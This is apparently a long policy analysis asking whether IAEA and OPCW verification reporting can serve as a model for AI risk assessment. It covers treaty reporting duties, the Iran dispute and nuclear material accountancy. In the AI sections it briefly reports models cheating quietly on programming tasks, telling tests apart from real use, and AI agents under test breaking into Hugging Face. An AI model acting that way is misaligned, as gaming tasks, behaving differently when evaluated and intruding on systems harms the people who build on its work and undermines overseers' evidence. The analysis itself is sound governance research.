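# Where nuclear and chemical verification reporting fails as a model for AI risk assessment

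## How inspectors publish conclusions from secret data, and why AI assessors look to them

In verification reporting, an inspecting body draws conclusions from what states declare and what its inspectors find, and reports them to its members and the public. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does it for chemical weapons and the civilian plants that could make them. Nearly all of the evidence stays secret, but governments, journalists and researchers mostly accept the two agencies' conclusions.

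International assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also have little public evidence to draw on, because the companies that build the most capable systems keep much of what they know about them private. People who work on AI governance therefore often propose the two agencies as a model. Whether the agencies are a suitable model depends on how they work.

### What the two agencies check

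The IAEA uses measures called safeguards to check that nuclear material does not end up in weapons. It applies them in 192 states, according to Madden (2026), an IAEA evaluator, in *Viewpoint*. Most of the legal duty to accept them comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the country and requires the state to keep records, report to the IAEA and let inspectors in. It gives inspectors only limited means of finding undeclared material. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, therefore approved an optional Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers put only selected facilities under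 safeguards, and three states outside the treaty accept checks on particular items.

Much of the work relies on equipment that inspectors leave in place between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's 2025 totals as nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

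The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and obliges states to destroy any they have. At the end of 2024 the convention bound 193 states. For its first quarter-century, the agency's largest task was to watch states destroy their stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, and by then inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category of weapon (OPCW, 2025). Most of the agency's remaining work is inspecting industry. Of its 229 inspections in 2024, 200 took place at industrial sites, many of which belong to ordinary chemical firms with trade secrets to protect.

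### Who reads which version

Both agencies release the same evidence in several versions, each less detailed and more widely shared than the one before.

For the IAEA, the bottom layer is the states' declarations and the inspectors' own data. In 2019 states sent in 778,615 reports of changes to their inventories and 1,295 full inventory listings, and inspectors carried out 2,179 inspections, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). Hardly any of this may leave the agency. Its safeguards rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), forbid it to publish or pass on anything it learns through safeguards, with narrow exceptions. Staff and the Board may have specific information only as far as their work requires. The Board may decide to publish summarised lists of the items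 under safeguards, but releasing anything more also requires the agreement of every state directly concerned. The later comprehensive agreements have a similar clause. The agency does report back to each inspected state about itself, and in 2019 it sent out some 3,000 statements and letters on inspections, designs and inventories.

The next layer above the raw data is the Safeguards Implementation Report, which IAEA staff write each spring about the previous year. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, a conclusion about a state requires enough inspection work, a review of all the relevant information on that state, and answers to any anomalies that came up. The 2019 edition is marked "For official use only" and "Restricted Distribution", although a copy has since appeared on an arms-control law blog. It is more than ninety pages long, with state-by-state tables at the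 back. On the first page, the Board is invited to take note of the report and authorise the release of two parts, the Safeguards Statement and a background text, which together make up roughly the first 21 pages. These parts become public because the Board approves their release each year.

The Safeguards Statement, at the top, takes up less than two pages. For each kind of agreement, it gives the number of states and the conclusion the IAEA reached about them.

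Governments that read the restricted report also discuss it in public. When the Board discussed the report for 2025 in June 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) cited two of its findings. The IAEA had reached its strongest finding, known as the broader conclusion, for 75 states. It could not draw any conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities.

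The OPCW has a more elaborate bottom layer, because it sorts documents by how much harm a leak could do. The OPCW (2008) set out its three classes in a supplement to its handbook on declarations. Information is Restricted if its disclosure would be prejudicial to the convention or to the interests of a state, a firm or a person. It is Protected if disclosure may cause substantial damage, and Highly Protected if disclosure would cause serious damage. The examples make the scale easier to grasp:

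- Restricted: general reports on the results of verification, and routine confidential correspondence with states.
- Protected: inspection reports, including any anomalies in them; agreements on how inspectors work at a given plant; unpublished details of production processes.
- Highly Protected: samples from inspected sites and the laboratory results; process flow diagrams; site plans and photographs; lists of customers with the quantities sold to each.

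The state that sends a document decides its class, so a state's declarations can fall into any of the three classes. In most inspections the plant may keep the most sensitive papers on site and show them only during the visit, so they never enter the OPCW's files. The OPCW releases nothing it received from a member state without that state's consent, even if the document is unclassified.

The OPCW's handling rules were strict. In 2008 an accredited diplomat had to bring confidential papers by appointment to room B.12 at its headquarters and hand them over in front of two staff members. E-mail, post and courier did not meet the standard. The OPCW added a secure electronic channel in 2014.

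The OPCW's staff use this material to write a classified Verification Implementation Report each year for the States Parties. The public gets an annual report on the convention as a whole and, for some years, a shorter verification summary. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) contains no classified information. The agency presented it as a way to increase transparency, especially for states without a mission in The Hague.

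Even these public documents can omit details to protect secrets. The report on 2024 lists eight states that had declared chemical weapons, but identifies one only as "a State Party" because it asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected. The overview of the 2018 summary records that 13 of that year's 241 industry inspections raised issues needing further attention, without naming the plants or countries involved.

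### One inventory on its way up

Finland is small enough to make the loss of detail easy to follow. Suppose the operator of a Finnish reactor takes stock in 2019 and lists all the nuclear material on site. The Finnish authorities send the list to the IAEA in Vienna. The table shows what happens to the list, with figures from the IAEA report for that year.

| Layer | Readers | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
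| Physical inventory listing | The Finnish authorities and IAEA safeguards staff | The material at one site, batch by batch |
| Finland's row in the restricted report | Governments on the Board | 9 facilities, 14 inspections, 17 person-days of inspection, 10 inventory listings received |
| Total for Finland's group of states, in the same report | Governments on the Board | 162,890 significant quantities of nuclear material |
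| Safeguards Statement | Anyone | A count of 69 states |

The first step in reporting omits the amount of nuclear material. Finland's row lists visits and paperwork but no quantities of plutonium or uranium, so a government on the Board can see how much work the inspectors did there but not how much material they were checking.

Amounts appear only in the group total, which combines Finland with Germany, Canada and many other states that had the broader conclusion. The unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a bomb cannot be excluded. About four fifths of the group's total is plutonium in spent fuel and reactor cores. Nobody could use the total to infer how much material a Finnish reactor holds. Even totals this broad come with caveats. For instance, the worldwide figure of 216,448 significant quantities includes an estimated 9,000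 of plutonium, contained in reactor fuel, that states had not yet had to report separately.

The statement omits both the quantities and the caveats. It counts Finland as one of 69 states for which the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. One state that had earlier received this finding did not receive it for 2019, but a reader could not tell that from the total. Readers who doubt the total have no data with which to recompute it, so they have to trust the judgement of people who have seen the listings.

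### Who assesses AI, and from what evidence

AI has no counterpart to either agency. Two international groups of scientists assess its risks, and both work by reading.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, by resolution 79/325. The panel is mandated to bring together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. Its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. It covers seven domains, from the course of AI science to human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also says that policymakers need scientific evidence before they act, but that it may be too late once the evidence is clear.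 Its next annual report is meant for a second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The *International AI Safety Report* is older and narrower. World leaders asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of human control. More than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the text, and they make no policy recommendations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the draft, but the writers had no right to read these companies' files.

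Both groups depend on a model's frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, for much of what they can learn about that model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they make their own case about how dangerous their models are and why. Most such practices were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. A risk report resembles a state's declaration in that the party under scrutiny writes it, but no inspector with a right of entry arrives afterwards.

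Evidence about a model bears on two easily confused properties, capability and propensity. Capability is what the model can do when someone prompts it well, gives it the right tools and gets it to try hard. Propensity is how readily it does something harmful or unwanted in ordinary use. A model that could guide a novice towards a biological weapon has a dangerous capability even if it refuses every such request. Quietly cheating on programming tasks shows a bad propensity, which even a model that isn't especially capable can have.

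Capability and propensity are both hard to establish. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not measured that capability, only failed to rule it out. Bengio and colleagues also report that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use. This makes propensity hard to estimate, since good behaviour in a test may then reveal little about behaviour elsewhere.

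### The argument from the inspectors

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" began in mid-2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that academics, companies, states and public figures, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, took up the idea within a few months. It has stayed popular. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Maas and Villalobos's catalogue of seven kinds of institution that scholars have proposed for AI, with the IAEA among the most frequent examples of the kind that enforces rules.

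Critics have answered that the IAEA has struggled with enforcement. They add that governments disagree about how serious the AI risk is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), met with a unified response. Others object that AI is software, with nothing physical to seal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that independent tests of models would supply the missing evidence about risk, and that training a frontier model takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, which are tangible even if the finished model is not.

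Most of this dispute is about whether an international body could make anyone comply. The argument about reporting is narrower and on its face stronger, because the agencies have a better record of publishing conclusions than of enforcing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, comes close to making this argument outright. Under the draft, a technical body could require tests of AI models that developers had declared, but member states could not access one another's models without the owner's permission. The drafters acknowledge a tension between closely guarding such information and informing the public, but they respond that the IAEA has published regular and detailed reports despite the confidentiality provision in its Statute.

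The IAEA's history supports publishing conclusions from secret data, but it offers much less support for letting one official publish the data itself. Detail about a particular state generally comes out when governments agree to release it, as when, in June 2026, the Board lifted the restriction on an IAEA (2026) report about Iran. The draft treaty would instead let a Director-General share detailed information whenever he or she thought it might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

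The argument for using inspectors as a model is that they publish conclusions but keep the data secret, and outsiders believe the conclusions anyway. On this view, belief therefore does not depend on open data, and a panel on AI could read developers' confidential evidence, publish its conclusions and expect the same trust.

The last step of the argument requires further premises. If outsiders' confidence does not come from open data, it must come from something else, which must also be present for AI. Four features of nuclear and chemical inspection seem the most likely sources of that confidence, and all four are premises of the argument.

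Readers of a favourable finding can assume that it does not rest on whatever the government chose to send, because a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has a legal duty to report. A gap in its reports is therefore a problem for the state and doesn't just leave inspectors with less evidence. The IAEA draws no conclusion about a state with no agreement in force, and ten NPT members were in that position at the end of 2019.

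Inspectors can also measure the material they judge. Two competent teams with access to the same store of plutonium should arrive at the same figure, within the error of their instruments, so it matters less who they are or what they expected to find. Nerve agent can likewise be measured in tonnes, but nobody has a comparable unit for an AI model's propensities.

A state answers for a reactor or chemical plant, and for the evidence about it, even when a private company runs the site. The state signed the treaty, the finding is about the state, and other governments can criticize it before the Board, as the EU did with Iran. Companies write AI risk reports, and they have signed no comparable treaty.

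The remaining premise is that the subject changes slowly. The IAEA's report on 2019 reached the Board at the end of April 2020, and the delay did little harm because nearly all the facilities it covered were still there and doing the same things. The number of nuclear facilities under safeguards grew by only about 7% over the ten years to 2019. An AI developer can retrain or replace a model in less time than the IAEA takes to write its annual report.

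## The duty to supply evidence: treaty obligations and voluntary cooperation

A safeguards conclusion starts with documents that a government must submit. The exact terms of that duty determine what inspectors can infer when a document is missing.

### What a state owes the inspectors

Comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a common template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state must run a national system that accounts for its nuclear material. Its first report, covering all the material under the agreement, is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that it reports changes in its stocks within 30 days of the end of each month, and sends a full balance within 30 days of every physical stocktake, listing each batch separately. It must also supply the design of each facility. If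 an unusual incident suggests that more material may have gone missing than an agreed limit allows, the state must send a special report without delay.

Inspectors then compare the reports with the operators' records and take their own measurements. If the IAEA still considers the state's information inadequate after hearing its explanations, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover places that routine visits do not. The agency has to consult the state first.

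The template also restricts the inspectors. They may ask only for the minimum they need, and a state can insist that they read sensitive design papers on its own premises. It can also object to individual inspectors, but repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) works in much the same way. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them. By the same deadline, and then every year, it must separately declare civilian chemicals and facilities that could serve a weapons programme. It must also admit inspectors to the sites that the convention makes subject to checks.

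The convention also gives its members rights against one another. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, which the other state must provide within ten days. It can also request a challenge inspection of any place on the other state's territory. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member governments, can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. The host may propose an alternative to full access, but it must make every reasonable effort to agree on a way of establishing the facts. The final report, which goes to all members, must include the team's assessment of how much access and cooperation it received.

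### What follows a refusal

Under the IAEA's template safeguards agreement, the Board can call on a state to take an urgent step without delay. It can also find that the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The Board can make this finding without proof that any material did, as long as the inspectors cannot rule it out, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

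Once the Board has made the finding, it may report the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's Statute also allows it to cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of equipment and suspend the state's membership privileges. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites, and the Board reported it to the Council within weeks.

The chemical regime begins more gently, with the OPCW's Director-General first trying to persuade the state to put things right, according to the legal commentary *The Compliance Provisions*. The commentary adds that the convention does not directly specify who decides whether a state has broken it, though the OPCW's governing bodies have enough latitude to decide. Under Article XII, the conference of all member states can suspend a state's rights under the convention and recommend collective measures against it. Particularly grave cases go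 to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

Neither the International Atomic Energy Agency nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can force a state to comply. Each can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

### What a reader can infer from silence

These duties change what missing evidence means. A state that doesn't send a required report has broken its agreement, and the IAEA can tell the Board so without knowing what the report would have contained. When a company has no duty to report, a missing test result could mean that the result was alarming, but it could equally mean that the company's lawyers were worried about trade secrets or that nobody ran the test.

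Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that one supplier of evidence in ten has a serious problem. Under a legal duty to report, suppose that 1% of the suppliers without a problem stay silent, along with 30% of those with one. A silent supplier then has a 77% chance of having a problem. If reporting is optional, suppose that 60% of the suppliers without a problem stay silent, along with 80% of those with one. Silence then raises the estimate from 10% to only about 13%. Most of the difference comes from the suppliers without a problem. A legal duty overrides their ordinary reasons for staying silent, so a supplier that still stays silent is more likely to have a problem.

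The well-known economic argument that no duty to disclose is needed rests on assumptions that fit frontier AI badly. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that sellers may reveal everything voluntarily. The seller with the best product discloses its quality, so buyers think less of those who have not. The next-best seller then discloses to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst has any reason to stay silent. The argument assumes that buyers know the seller has the information, that they can check it, and that disclosing it has few drawbacks. Outsiders often don't know which tests an AI developer ran, and they can't repeat them on an unreleased model. Some results, such as detailed findings on biological weapons, would be dangerous to publish even if they were reassuring overall.

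Those who supply evidence voluntarily also choose what to show. A developer could run ten tests and publish only the seven reassuring ones without stating anything false. If a state listed only seven of its ten batches of plutonium, its declaration would be false, and inspectors with access to the store could count the other three.

### What AI assessors can demand

No international body can make an AI developer hand over evidence. The resolution that created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the panel no right to request a company's documents or test an unreleased model. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. That independence may protect their judgement, but it doesn't give them access to evidence.

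The panel's lack of access affects what it can write. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* points out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet bases its claims about capabilities heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel's first thematic brief, announced in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also relied on the companies' own disclosures, along with an investigation by the evaluator METR, to assess how AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

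Some governments see more than the panel does. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models, in some cases before release. In August 2024 the US center, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. These arrangements can produce better evidence than a published report because government staff run their own tests. But access depends on the developer's consent, so an institute has to negotiate for more time or for a version of the model without safeguards.

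A few laws now go further. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. Companies can choose to follow its Code of Practice to meet these duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Instrument | What a developer must supply | Who receives it | Can an international body see it? |
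| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents on request; reports of serious incidents; access to the model if the Commission decides to evaluate it | The European Commission, mainly its AI Office | It has no right to. The Commission may share confidential material with other countries' regulators under confidentiality arrangements |
| EU Code of Practice | From signatories, a safety framework and a report on each of the most powerful models | The AI Office | Only what the company publishes, sometimes a summary |
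| SB 53 | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model; incident reports; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The public for the framework and model reports; California's Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Only the published documents. The state may pass incident reports to the federal government |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The public for the framework; a New York state office for the incident reports | Only the published documents |
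| UK and US testing agreements | Whatever the developer has agreed to | The government institute | Only what the parties agree to release |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a safeguards agreement. The Commission can examine a model through its programming interface or ask for the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. A company that refuses access, or answers a formal request with misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Withholding evidence about a model can therefore be an offence in itself, much as it is for a state under safeguards. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, but it must still meet the Act's obligations.

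Even so, the Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. SB 53 is weaker in most respects, with penalties capped at $1 million per violation, but it covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, but the state gets no right to enter their premises to check those assessments. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state plans to publish only anonymised summaries of them.

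An international assessor therefore gets little direct benefit from these laws. The Commission might learn that a company had refused to hand over a crucial test, but the UN panel might never hear of it. The IAEA, by contrast, receives evidence directly and reports on what is missing.

### Promises that a company can take back

Outsiders depend on a developer's promises where the law requires nothing. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in a new version of the policy. It reasoned that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

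That argument may be persuasive, but Anthropic could make the change easily because it needed no other party's consent and no outside body could declare the old promise still binding. The old promise also concerned the company's conduct, not the evidence it would supply. On evidence, the new policy arguably promised more than before, because it committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports. But Anthropic can revise that commitment in the same way.

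SB 53 makes such changes easier to see. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can face penalties for breaking its published framework, but it may still replace that framework with a weaker one.

States can also leave a treaty. The NPT allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing. A withdrawing government has to declare openly that it is giving up the whole treaty, which is much more conspicuous than revising a company policy.

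### Iran and the limits of a legal duty

In 2025 Iran stopped supplying most of the evidence it was obliged to provide but stayed in the NPT, so its case tests how well a legal duty secures evidence. On 12 June that year the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities amounted to non-compliance. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

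Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency halted its inspections for safety reasons, and recorded that Iran agreed to this (IAEA, 2025). So the first gap in the evidence after the attacks did not result from an Iranian refusal.

On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September the two sides agreed in Cairo on practical steps for resuming inspections. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran had done nothing to carry them out by mid-November. On 20 November the IAEA Board voted by 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to urge Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement. Iran formally terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

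Iran blames the attacks, and told the agency in a letter of 2 February 2026 that past aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Inspectors had still visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once since June 2025, except a power plant under construction at Karun, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its inspections once more. By its June report, it had regained access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

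The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) supports this position at least on duration, since it keeps the agreement in force for as long as Iran belongs to the NPT.

Rubble and the threat of further strikes are serious reasons for Iran not to send people into a bombed enrichment plant. They do less to explain why it has not filed a written report on the damaged sites and the material in them. The agency told Iran in November 2025 that this report was due "without delay". However, a document showing where the surviving uranium is would be very useful to anyone planning another strike. Iran has complained to the agency about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme,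 and stressed the need for confidentiality, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). An outsider can't tell from the missing evidence whether Iran is hiding a diversion, protecting its stock or using access to bargain.

The duty nevertheless let readers outside the agency learn which Iranian reports were overdue, which facilities inspectors had not entered, and since when. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. The gap in its conclusions on Iran for 2025 followed, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5f* (2026) blamed it on Iran's lack of cooperation. The material that inspectors can no longer verify includes 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%.

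Enforcement has been less impressive. In June 2026 the Board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It referred Iran on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the referral. The referral was Iran's first in 20 years, but observers saw it as largely symbolic when the Council met on 27 October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

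The dispute had barely moved by November 2026. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards once conditions allowed, the Associated Press reported. The agency proposed "technical and gradual measures" and said it was ready to return at short notice. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

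Iran's obligation has thus not secured the missing evidence, but it has let the agency establish who must supply what and raise the matter every quarter. If a developer ended a voluntary testing agreement, the institute could announce that it no longer had access, but it would have no grounds for calling the developer in breach.

### The voluntary parts of the inspectors' regimes

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the nuclear regime is also partly voluntary. The Additional Protocol is optional, even though experience, notably in North Korea, had shown that inspectors needed the legal authority it adds, as the IAEA explains in its account of strengthening safeguards.

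Iran signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily for some years and stopped in February 2021. Since then the IAEA has been unable to make the wider visits that the protocol allows, and Iran has sent no updated declarations under it. In stopping, Iran acted much like a company withdrawing from a voluntary arrangement, although UN resolutions have since called on it to comply.

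The reply is a good one, and it shows that an assessor can use optional evidence. But in the nuclear case, that evidence adds to a compulsory minimum. A state without a protocol must still account for all its declared material, and everyone knows in advance that the agency will not give credible assurance that such a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. Readers of an international AI assessment have no such minimum to rely on. An AI panel could still limit how favourable a finding can be when certain evidence is withheld, but it would need to set that rule before it knew which companies would cooperate.

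The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. No state has used the convention's procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons either. Only a member state can start either process. The European Leadership Network's *The alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* points out that the Director-General cannot.

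Many states have also not completed the practical preparations that the convention requires. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not designated the points of entry that inspection teams would use, and 107 had provided no record of the radio frequencies available to those teams.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of a surprise inspection may have deterred some cheating, but states may also avoid requesting one because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them, or because they fear retaliation. It is unclear from the record which effect matters more. Since challenge inspections have never exposed anyone, outsiders' trust in the OPCW has to come from routine inspections and from missions that states have asked for. Those missions, improvised under other parts of the convention, have gone to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia.

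This weakens the case that AI risk assessment depends above all on a right of entry. A duty to file complete test results on a schedule might help an assessor more than a right to enter data centres if no government dared to use it.

### Can a duty work without enforcement?

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, argues from three cases that the IAEA and the OPCW depend on powerful states when a country breaches its obligations. Iran's secret nuclear programme led to an IAEA investigation, Security Council sanctions and eventually the 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The United States badly weakened the deal by leaving it in 2018. The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding it in violation, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked tougher action in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia itself of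 using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Wasil notes that no official OPCW investigation of those allegations followed.

Wasil still credits such agencies with giving governments valuable information. He argues that designers of AI agreements should expect compliance to rise and fall with politics, and that the agreements could give safety research more time even if they did not last forever.

Later events in Ukraine fit his argument. OPCW laboratories confirmed that grenades used there contained a riot control agent, which the convention forbids in warfare. The mission's mandate did not extend to establishing who had used it, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Most readers would want to know who was responsible, but inspectors could not tell them, despite good physical evidence, because the request had not covered that question.

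Syria's old government had a duty to declare its whole chemical weapons programme but failed to do so. A UN official told the Security Council in March 2026 that more than 100 sites beyond those it declared may have been involved (Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). The duty did not prevent a false declaration, and sanctions did not correct it, but the duty still bound Syria after the government changed. The new authorities have worked with the OPCW to establish the full extent of the programme, and in January 2026 they supplied the information inspectors needed to visit a location holding undeclared items. Some of those items may count as chemical weapons, according to the OPCW (2026).

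Wasil's cases therefore give more reason to doubt that an international AI body could force a developer or a government to comply than to doubt the value of obliging them to supply evidence. An assessor with a right to evidence but no power to enforce it could still publish a list of what it had not received. The UN panel cannot draw up such a list because no developer is obliged to give it evidence.

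## What is measured: counted material and judged behaviour

An assessor who has all the evidence must still turn it into a finding that a second competent team could reproduce. Nuclear inspectors do this mainly by counting, weighing and sampling material, then comparing the results with the operator's accounting records.

### A balance sheet for plutonium

This technique, material accountancy, works much like a warehouse audit. The operator takes stock at regular intervals, and inspectors calculate how much material is unaccounted for (MUF). The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary gives the equation, which in plain words is:

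MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg should have 600 kg left. If the closing stocktake finds 560 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for. At a site that handles only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result points to an accounting mistake or a missing item. A plant that processes powders and liquids rarely gets zero, because its instruments have errors and some material sticks to the equipment. It can even appear to have gained plutonium.

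Inspectors judge such a gap against the significant quantity. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg for plutonium, so the 40 kg gap amounts to five significant quantities. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg of uranium-235 if it is less enriched. These amounts allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

Some critics consider the official thresholds too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb needs about 6 kg of plutonium if its makers have little technical skill and 3 kg if they are highly skilled. The official threshold is therefore partly a convention. But both sides state their thresholds in kilograms, and lowering the threshold would not change the measured weight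 of any material.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total. The unverified 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of one significant quantity, so it hardly affected the estimate.

That precision applies only to the date of the estimate. Iran has since refused inspectors most access, and the agency can't give the stock's present size, composition or location. Readers still know what the inspectors are looking for and roughly how many weapons the material could supply.

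### How much could go missing unnoticed

Accountancy is much less precise at a large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The IAEA lists the error it expects when different kinds of plant balance their nuclear material accounts, based on operating experience in the 1970s. The expected error ranges from 0.2% at enrichment plants to 25% for stored waste, and is 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

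At a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error means a standard deviation of 80 kg. Inspectors who want false alarms in no more than 5% of years must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A loss of 132 kg would set it off only half the time, because the measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. A loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to be caught 95% of the time. That makes 3.29 standard deviations, or about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the official measure.

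Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar calculation in 1990. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that Miller put the limit at 246 kg for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg. If only 8 kg were missing from the 8,000 kg plant, the probability of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. An annual balance at such a plant is therefore almost useless for detecting the loss of a single bomb's worth.

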